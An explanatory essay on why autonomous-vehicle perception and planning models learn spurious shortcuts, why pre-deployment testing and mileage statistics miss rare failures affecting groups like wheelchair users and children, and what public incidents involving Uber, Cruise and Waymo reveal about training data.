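A car's own recent motion can play the same role as the number on the screen. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple network trained to plan the car's path without camera or lidar data. It received the car's past path, speed and acceleration, plus a command such as "turn left". On the nuScenes dataset, its planned paths were on average about as close to the human driver's as those of systems that used the cameras,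 and in some comparisons closer.

The car drives straight ahead in about 74% of the nuScenes dataset, according to Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, so continuing at the current speed and in the current direction is usually close to what the human did. They found that planners given the car's speed tend to rely mainly on it and make little use of the camera images. Such a planner could score well and still drive straight at a pedestrian, because the moments when a driver swerved or braked for someone are a small part of the average.

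A planner that copies a human driver's recorded motion can fail as soon as the human stops driving, even on the streets where the recordings were made.

It is unclear whether the complete driving systems of 2025 and 2026 still rely this heavily on their own motion. A planner legitimately needs the car's speed to calculate how hard to brake, but a good score on nuScenes doesn't show how the planner uses that input. To find out, a tester would have to change the speed reading while keeping the scene the same, separately add a pedestrian while keeping the speed the same, and compare how much each change affects the plan.

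### Road users who should make no difference

Forecasts can also depend on road users who have no influence on the outcome. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured this in *CausalAgents*, using Waymo's public dataset of recorded traffic. Labellers marked every road user whose presence affected the recording vehicle's driving in any way. The researchers then deleted road users that nobody had marked, such as a car parked well away from the vehicle's route, and reran several forecasting models.

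Each model proposes several possible paths for the vehicle. The usual measure of error is the average distance between the true path and the closest proposed path. Deleting the road users changed this error by 25% to 38%, depending on the model, when it should hardly have changed if they were irrelevant.

Part of the change could come from the editing, since a street with its parked cars deleted may look unlike anything in the training data. Labellers may also have overlooked road users who slightly affected the driving, but a change of a quarter or more is hard to explain by such mistakes alone. A model can lower its average error by treating parked cars as a sign of low speed, for example, because they often accompany slow driving on residential streets. It may then predict that traffic will move faster than it does when the kerb on the same street is empty.

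### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

More data can strengthen a wrong forecast, according to an account by Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In *We Count*, a talk for a workshop on machine learning and the web during the COVID-19 pandemic, she recalls that in 2015 she tested models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. Her test case was a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. With every model, the vehicle would have driven on and run the friend over.

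The developers told her to come back when the models had learned from more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the models made the same choice with greater confidence. She thinks the new data had strengthened the models' prediction that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

The account is Treviranus's own testimony, and there appear to be no published test data to support it. In the talk, she does not name the developers or the models, give confidence figures, or explain whether the test used a simulator or recorded sensor data. She does not mention the test in her 2017 article about the friend who pushes himself backwards, which appeared two years after the date she gives for the first test. She does announce in the article a series of secret tests, due to start that October, in which developers' systems would face unusual cases. The friend in the talk is a woman,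 so Treviranus may know two people who move this way, or she may have changed details to protect someone's privacy.

The effect she describes is plausible. Suppose a model has learned from 20 wheelchair users, all of whom moved forwards. A common way to estimate from few cases is to add one imaginary example of each outcome, which gives odds of 21 to 1 that the next wheelchair user will move forwards. If the model had learned from 2,000 wheelchair users who all moved forwards, the odds would be 2,001 to 1.

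Now a woman rolls backwards into the intersection, and half a second of sensor data is 55 times as likely if she is moving backwards as if she is not. The model trained on 20 people puts the probability that she is moving backwards at 72%, while the model trained on 2,000 puts it at 3% and will need more sensor data before its forecast changes. Adding 40 recordings of people moving backwards to the 2,000 would raise the second model's estimate to 53%.

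## Why tests before deployment miss these failures

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its developer tests the software on recordings, in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver. A car that fails to detect wheelchair users, or that uses the colour of people's coats to predict whether they will cross the road, can do well in all of these tests.

### A test set with the same faults

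A spurious rule usually scores well on examples held back from the training recordings. In the example of the station and the residential street, the coat-colour rule beats the weaker pose cue on held-out clips, so a developer who chooses the higher-scoring rule ends up with one that does no better than chance in the new district. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a spurious feature when the relevant features are noisier. Held-out clips have the same noise as the training clips, so the same feature scores better on them.

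Test results depend on how the developer divides the recordings. If a program assigns single images to training and testing at random, two frames of the same pedestrian a tenth of a second apart can be split between the two sets, so the detector is tested on someone it was trained on. Holding back whole streets or cities for testing is stricter, but it exposes the coat rule only if clothing and crossing are related differently in those places. A company that records outside ten railway stations and holds back two may well find that dark coats also predict crossing at those two.

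### What an overall miss rate hides

Suppose 0.5% of pedestrians belong to a group that a detector misses 40% of the time, and it misses 5% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is:

0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 5% = 0.2% + 4.975% = 5.175%

If the detector found this group as reliably as everyone else, its overall miss rate would be 5%. In a test on 10,000 pedestrians, chance alone typically moves a 5% miss rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so nobody could tell from the overall rate that anything was wrong. About 50 of the 10,000 pedestrians belong to the group, and the detector misses about 20 of them. An engineer who looked through every miss would find those 20 among nearly 500 misses of other people. As in the earlier wheelchair example, a new version can miss more of the group and still get a better overall score.

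### Attributes nobody labelled

Splitting the score by group reveals the problem if somebody has recorded who belongs to each group. Many test sets label people only as pedestrians, so the studies of detection by age began with researchers labelling children by hand. Methods that search automatically for failing subgroups reduce this work, but somebody still has to judge what the people in a flagged cluster have in common.

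Testers may also not think to check the attribute that matters. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on data from rain or road works. A test set recorded in the same conditions as the training data would have contained few people in yellow, and probably no label for the colour.

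Even when test data is labelled for each attribute, a detector can still fail on particular combinations of them. A modest labelling scheme might record three age groups, four ways of getting around, three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three levels of occlusion, four orientations to the car and three distances from it, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 5,184 combinations. Checking only pairs of attribute values reduces the number to 246. But a detector could find most wheelchair users at dusk, most wheelchair users who are side-on and most people who are side-on at dusk, and still miss a wheelchair user who is side-on at dusk.

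Some combinations of familiar objects change what the car should do. Koopman imagines a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, so a test that scores how well the car detects each one would not reveal whether the car confuses the two situations.

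### Three hundred encounters

Once testers have defined and labelled a group, they need enough encounters with it. If the true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

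The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It gives the earlier figure of about 300 wheelchair users to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the car fails once, the tester needs about 470 encounters to support the same claim.

If the group turns up once in a million encounters, a car that meets people by chance needs about 300 million encounters to reach those 300. A failure rate of 1% is also a lenient target for a machine that can kill. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels rare cases for developers, told the trade publication Tech Brew that traditional car companies have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. If those are shares of encounters handled correctly, showing that a car meets the higher bar takes 100,000 encounters without a failure, compared with 3,000 for the lower one.

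### How many miles would be enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same formula to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Real cars crash, so they also calculated the distances for more realistic questions.

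| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

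In the last row, the test has a one-in-five chance of failing to show a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a vehicle is safe in terms of deaths and injuries, and that developers also need other methods.

Richard Young, a safety consultant, thinks the distances needed are usually smaller. His *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) calculates that fleets in California, the United States and China need only millions of miles to meet a standard for fatal crashes, though Sweden would need 1.9 billion because fatal crashes are so rare on its roads. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since "millions of miles" could include the figure of 275 million.

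The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that we need only decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, and that society already gives this benefit of the doubt to teenagers who pass a very basic test. By the 3/*n* rule, about 138 million miles without a death would show that the death rate is no more than twice the human one. But examiners can trust a short test because they know roughly what mistakes teenagers make. A new driver may go too fast, but she will recognise a man in a wheelchair as a person, and nobody can assume that a detector will.

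Prior confidence also affects the statistical conclusions engineers can draw from a test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem pointed out that nobody develops a vehicle without precautions, so miles add to confidence that engineers already have. He still found that strong claims are hard to prove and depend heavily on that initial confidence. Suppose a detector's miss rate for wheelchair users is either 1% or 20%, and it detects all ten wheelchair users in a test. An engineer who thought beforehand that the 20% rate had a one-in-ten chance of being correct should now put that chance at about 1%. An engineer who thought the two rates equally likely should still put it at about 11%. If the training data contained only a dozen or so wheelchair users, starting from an even chance seems more reasonable.

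### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Test driving also reveals failures that engineers can fix. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and asked what a billion miles of testing would achieve.

If a car meets a surprise about once every million miles, and there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each kind occurs about once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the car meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once every 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only about 1% of them. After the engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so the testing has reduced the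 rate of surprises by only about 1%.

Both cars meet about 1,000 surprises during the test. For the car that faces 100 kinds of surprise, about 95% of new surprises repeat an earlier kind once it has covered 300 million miles. For the car that faces 100,000 kinds, only about five of the 1,000 are repeats. A company could use the share of repeats in its logs to judge which situation it is in, but that share depends on how its engineers sort the cases. One engineer might file a missed cyclist in yellow and a missed road worker in yellow under the same fault, while another might file them separately.

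In 2018 Koopman treated it as an open question whether real roads resemble the second case. He now writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless vehicle company May Mobility, made a similar point to Tech Brew. He thinks cars will need to reason about situations they have never seen, an approach his company has an interest in promoting. People on the street probably fall between Koopman's cases. There are few enough kinds of people, such as wheelchair users, children and road workers, to name each one, but their combinations with clothing, posture, light and place are too many to list.

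### Models that tie on the test

The arithmetic above applies to one fixed model, but developers retrain their models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) examines what retraining can change. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

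D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained one. The copies of each network differed only in random details of training. They scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on stress tests, which included deliberately degraded photographs. Similarly, medical imaging models that did equally well on eye photographs from familiar cameras differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers also compared how well models diagnosed skin conditions across patients' skin types, but some of those groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

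A routine retraining could therefore change whom a pedestrian detector misses while its score stays the same. If a detector misses none of 300 wheelchair users in a test, that result applies only to the copy tested. A company that trains another copy, even on the same data, has to test again or find some other reason to trust the new copy. Training several copies does help engineers decide which cases to examine first, because when the copies disagree about whether a shape is a person, the training data did not determine the answer.

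### What explanation methods reveal

An engineer could try to see what a model relies on instead of waiting for it to fail. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of software for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output. Concept activation measures how much the output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "stripes". Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

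The researchers planted false cues so that they would know the right answer. In a set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. For other models, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They called a model spurious only if adding the cue to other images made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. A normal model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue.

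When an image contained the tag, the heat maps of spurious models highlighted it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily mistake a normal model for a spurious one. Heat maps and concept activation both had trouble detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

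An engineer who does not know about a cue may inspect only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the methods gave a conclusive warning in that situation. For three of the four heat-map methods, maps from spurious and normal models did differ, with similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42. But in practice an engineer has one model and no normal copy to compare it with.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed models for deployment from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw no explanations gave the spurious model a median of 4. Those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation, but got no hint about possible cues, gave it a median of 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who had been warned about such cues, only those using concept activation rejected the model, with a median of 2.

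*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring these methods and concludes that some may be effective for unknown cues after all. Neither paper resolves a practical difficulty for driving. A pedestrian's coat covers the same pixels as her torso, so highlighting that area doesn't show whether the detector uses body shape or colour. Dusk is also hard to highlight because it has no particular location in the image.

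Adebayo and colleagues checked for a spurious model more directly, by adding the cue and counting how often the model's answer changed. An engineer can do the same for coat colour by recolouring the coats in the test clips, but only if someone already suspects that coat colour affects the answer.

### Simulators, replayed logs and safety drivers

Simulators let a company stage thousands of rare encounters at low cost. In slides from 2018, Koopman notes that engineers have to trade realism against cost, and that a simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. If no simulated pedestrian moves backwards in a wheelchair, the tests can't show whether the car would hit someone who does. The simulated people may also come from the same recordings as the training data. If a company trains its simulated pedestrians on city-centre crossings where people wait at the kerb, they will wait too, and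 a forecasting model that predicts waiting will score well.

Some simulations skip detection by giving the planner a finished list of objects. That list includes every pedestrian, even those the cameras would have missed. Rendering full camera images does test detection, but the system could then miss a wheelchair because it looks artificial, or detect one because it is cleaner and easier to see than a real one.

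Replaying recorded drives keeps the real images and the real people, but those people can't react to the new software. If a woman waited at the kerb because the recording car kept its speed, she still waits in the replay when the new software slows down for her, and the test counts the braking as needless. If she crossed because the recording car slowed down, and the new software keeps its speed, the replay shows a collision, even though she might have stayed at the kerb in real traffic. The recorded images also no longer show what the car's cameras would have seen once its path differs much from the recorded one.

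Old detection errors can also carry over into new tests. If engineers score new software against labels that the previous detector produced, a child whom both detectors miss does not count as a miss. Human labellers can correct this for the clips they review.

Closed-track tests use real sensors and real braking, but they are expensive, and Koopman's warning about things nobody thought of also applies to them. For example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's standard test could not have exposed the failures involving pedestrians in reflective strips, because its dummies never wear them.

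In tests on public roads, a safety driver prevents crashes that would have revealed faults in the car. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each takeover afterwards to estimate what the car would have done without it, but this estimate depends on a model of how the pedestrian would have behaved. A careful driver may also take over early near a school or a person on crutches. The log then contains few unaided encounters with the people the car may be least able to detect, and an early takeover can look like the driver's caution rather than the car's failure.

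The safety driver cannot catch every failure either. Koopman says the driver must know how the car normally behaves, notice when it behaves abnormally, and recover in time. If the car normally brakes late for pedestrians, the driver may not realise that it has failed to detect one until hard braking is no longer enough. Pedestrians may also behave differently during tests than after deployment, because they can see someone behind the wheel.

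### What staged tests and driverless fleets add

Staged tests can create the rare encounters that, in the early mileage arguments, a car must wait for. If a group appears once in a million encounters, testers can still stage 300 encounters with it on a track in a few weeks. In a small number of runs, the institute's trials with reflective strips exposed a failure that would have been very hard to find in crash statistics.

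Testers can also combine staged results with estimates of how often a situation arises. If a situation occurs once every million miles and the car fails in fewer than 1% of staged runs, that situation causes less than one failure per 100 million miles. This holds only if the staged runs resemble real encounters. Three hundred runs with one dummy in one wheelchair show only that the car can detect that dummy in that wheelchair. To draw conclusions about wheelchair users in general, testers have to vary the chair, the person, the direction of travel, the clothing and the light.

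Driverless fleets have now driven far enough to answer another part of the mileage argument. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo's total is now above 200 million, which exceeds the distances that RAND calculated for showing a 20% improvement in injuries (161 million) and crashes (65 million). It is still too short to show the same improvement in deaths. At the 2013 American rate, there would be about two deaths over that distance with human drivers, and even a record of no deaths would only show a rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles.

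A fair comparison also needs human drivers on similar streets, since the RAND figures cover all American roads and every type of motor vehicle. It should allow for unreported human crashes too, which raises the human injury rate in the RAND report from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. Using the uncorrected rate makes a driverless fleet that reports every injury look worse than it is. The fleet's record also combines miles driven by several versions of the software. It includes the effect of staff who assist the cars remotely, which is why Koopman describes current robotaxi services as hybrids of computer and human drivers.

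A good record of this kind is evidence that a fleet injures fewer people overall, but it is poor evidence about the risk to a small group. At the RAND rate, human drivers would cause about 154 reported injuries over 200 million miles. If a tenth of the injured were pedestrians, and 0.2% of those pedestrians used wheelchairs, human drivers would be expected to injure 0.03 wheelchair users over that distance. A fleet ten times as dangerous to wheelchair users would be expected to injure 0.3, and would have nearly a three-in-four chance of injuring none. The same fleet could have an overall injury rate 80% below that of human drivers.

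A large fleet can also fail in common situations. Waymo, for example, issued a recall over school buses, which Tech Brew notes are too common to count as a rare case. Crash totals are slow to reveal such faults because most errors near people end without a crash. A car that fails to detect a child on the pavement usually drives past without harming her, and only the company's own data could show the error.

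Fleets could provide much stronger evidence about small groups if companies published how many members of each group their cars had passed. If a fleet met one wheelchair user every 100 miles, 200 million miles would include two million encounters. If none led to a collision, the company could be 95% confident that the collision rate was below 1.5 per million encounters. But a car can count only the wheelchair users it detects. To estimate how many it missed, the company would need people to do a separate count in a random sample of the raw video.

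## What incidents on public roads show about training data

Cars operated by Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all mishandled encounters with people or the kinds of scene that driving datasets cover poorly. No official body has published a finding that unrepresentative training data caused any of these failures. The best-documented failures involve rules that engineers wrote. Where a shortage of data is a plausible cause, outsiders lack the records to check.

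### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the software's computations in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

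| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
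| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. The software then predicted her movement from her past positions and a goal it assigned to each class of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

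Uber had set its software to brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and to build up to that rate gradually. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers at that speed in a little over two seconds. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have left enough time to stop. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before braking, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit her.

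NTSB investigators wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her a goal, because it assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

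People decided which classes of object Uber's software would assign goals to, when it would discard an object's past positions and when it would delay braking. These look like engineers' assumptions rather than learned rules, and more recordings would not have changed them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed.

The changes of class are harder to explain. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads might well switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". So might a well-trained one that had only a few laser points to work from, or one whose engineers had built in the assumption that pedestrians appear only in certain places. The investigators did not mention the system's training examples in their account of how it classified objects. Uber's fleet had driven that route about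 50,000 times, so it had many chances to record people crossing between crosswalks, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those people Uber labelled. Unrepresentative data is a plausible but unproven cause of the misclassification.

The official probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. NTSB investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its failure to manage the risk from software that could not correctly classify a person crossing mid-block or predict their path. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the factory braking avoided a collision in 17. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is not evidence that Volvo's detector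 would have recognised her.

### Children at Cruise and in Santa Monica

Internal documents from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, come closest to an internal admission of a data shortage. The Intercept reported in November 2023 that Cruise staff had warned in these documents that the cars might not take extra care around children. Staff reportedly also wrote that the company had encountered too few children on the road to estimate the risk well, and that it lacked a precise classifier for small road users.

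Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or to take appropriate care around them. It acknowledged that some cars had briefly lost track of children at the roadside in simulations that summer, and said it had fixed the problem. It also said that no Cruise car had hit a child on the road, and estimated the risk at one such collision every 300 million miles.

A company can have too few encounters with children to estimate the risk of hitting one and still have enough labelled examples to train its detector. The two shortages often have the same cause, though, and detectors in published tests do miss children more often than adults. By the 3/*n* rule, Cruise would have needed about 900 million miles without hitting a child to support its own figure, so it must have relied on extrapolation rather than a count of collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December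 2024, and there is no known official finding. A data shortage is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from leaked documents, and the company denied it.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

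Waymo says that its car detected the child at once. If so, training the detector on more pictures of children would not have prevented the collision, but driving more slowly beforehand might have. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car that starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 15 mph, the car would stop in about 5 metres, but at 25 mph it would still be moving at about 13 mph when it reached the child.

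NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car drove carefully enough for a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, and what the car did after the impact. Training data could still matter if a model learns from recordings when to slow down, because outside a school it has to allow for children it cannot yet see. However, nothing published so far about the collision suggests that Waymo's recordings included too few such scenes.

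### Waymo cars and school buses

Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped and extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta passed one. According to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down its other side. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* More training pictures of flashing lights would not help a car in that position, which would have to infer from the stationary bus and the children that it should wait.

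Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, perhaps because its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported 24 violations there between August 2025 and mid-January 2026.

Waymo described a defect behind some of these incidents in a recall notice filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had slowed or stopped for the bus and then set off again too early. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.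 Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that clearing the way no longer took precedence over waiting for the bus.

By this account, the cars had detected the bus, and the fault lay in how a forecast interacted with a priority that engineers had set. Training data could have caused a flaw in the forecast. If most of the stationary buses in a model's training recordings are city buses about to pull out, the model will predict that a school bus will pull out too. But this is conjecture. Waymo attributed the defect to a change of method and did not mention data.

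The violations continued after the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's lawyer counted five more by 20 November, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software. Others followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, when every car had the update. By then Waymo had also announced the recall. According to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined the district's request to suspend service while pupils were travelling.

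In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. A Waymo spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the company had worked with the district on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This is the best public evidence that Waymo considered its data on school buses incomplete, but it is not conclusive, because engineers also collect data to check a repair they have already made. The session produced many images, but they may have added little variety because they all came from one parking lot on one day. The district's head of transport told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed.

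A person made the decisive mistake in the 12 January violation. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The prompt suggests that the software was unsure about a bus in good viewing conditions, which would fit a shortage of training examples, but the prompt would also fit a policy of always asking a person before passing a bus. NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

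Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Drivers often pass stopped school buses in Austin, where the school district now records a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from at least 10,000 before it installed the cameras. A model trained to imitate human drivers could therefore learn to do the same, even from recordings that perfectly represent the city's traffic. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars learned the behaviour this way.

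An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The cars in a fleet cannot learn individually in this way because they all run much the same software, so a fault recurs until the company changes something. Comparing Waymo's fleet with individual drivers is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because the fleet meets far more school buses than any single driver does. A fair comparison would use violations per stopped bus, but Waymo has not published how many stopped buses its cars have met.

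On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, and that the total is hidden. The query is not a finding, and its purpose includes identifying "the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

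Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. Austin alone had four violations in the month or so from 11 December. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 20 in the roughly five months of school term between March and November, so having none would be strong evidence of improvement. The improvement could have come from new training data, a revised rule, better instructions for remote assistants or routes that avoid buses, and the absence of violations would not show which. A shortage of training data is a plausible explanation for the cars' apparent uncertainty about flashing lights, but the evidence does not support it as the cause of the defect that Waymo recalled.

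### Floodwater and freeway work zones

Two recalls in 2026 involved conditions that are rare in most driving data. One concerned an empty Waymo car that met a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The failure was therefore in how the car responded after detecting the water. A planner trained on drivers who slow for puddles and carry on might behave like this, but so might one with a badly chosen threshold, and nothing in the report favours either explanation. As an interim remedy for the 3,791 affected vehicles, Waymo stopped operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not change the model's behaviour in floodwater.

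Unrepresentative training data is a more plausible cause in the recall over freeway work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the work zone.

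A model trained on few examples of road works could be expected to miss some, and road works are scarce in at least the main public datasets. But Waymo's "and/or" makes it unclear how many of the 13 cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it but went in to avoid something else. By 29 June Waymo had given all its driverless cars software that improved recognition, changed the priorities and lowered their speed near suspected road works. Because all three changes came together, even a perfect record afterwards would not identify the cause, and the record may not have been perfect. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, mentions that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars entered closed work zones, but a passing mention is weak evidence for so large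 a step.

### What it would take to blame the data

To attribute a failure to training data, an investigator has to show that the car would have behaved differently if the data had been different. Investigators start with the car's logs, which let them tell whether detection, forecasting or planning went wrong. They had such logs for Tempe, which is why so much is known about that crash. They have less to examine when a system turns pixels directly into steering.

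The investigator then needs the exact version of the model that was driving, the data it was trained on, and labels detailed enough to count similar cases. For the Austin bus incident of 12 January, the investigator would count examples of school buses with flashing lights, seen from the oncoming lanes in daylight. A low count would raise suspicion about the training data but prove little, because models sometimes handle rare cases well and fail on common ones.

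Retraining would provide much better evidence. Suppose engineers train 20 copies of the original model, and 18 fail when tested on the recorded scene. They train 20 more after adding 2,000 clips of ordinary traffic, and 17 fail. They train another 20 after adding 2,000 clips of school buses instead, and only 2 fail. The school bus clips must have made the difference, because adding as many clips of ordinary traffic barely changed the number of failures. The engineers need many copies because retraining alone can change which cases a model gets wrong. The result would still leave some doubt about the original fault, since extra examples can also help a model compensate for a poor camera.

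If the investigator suspects that the model learned a spurious rule, engineers can first alter the cue it may rely on, for instance by removing the bicycle from the Tempe recording, and see whether the classification changes. They would then have to search the training data for the association that led the model to rely on that cue.

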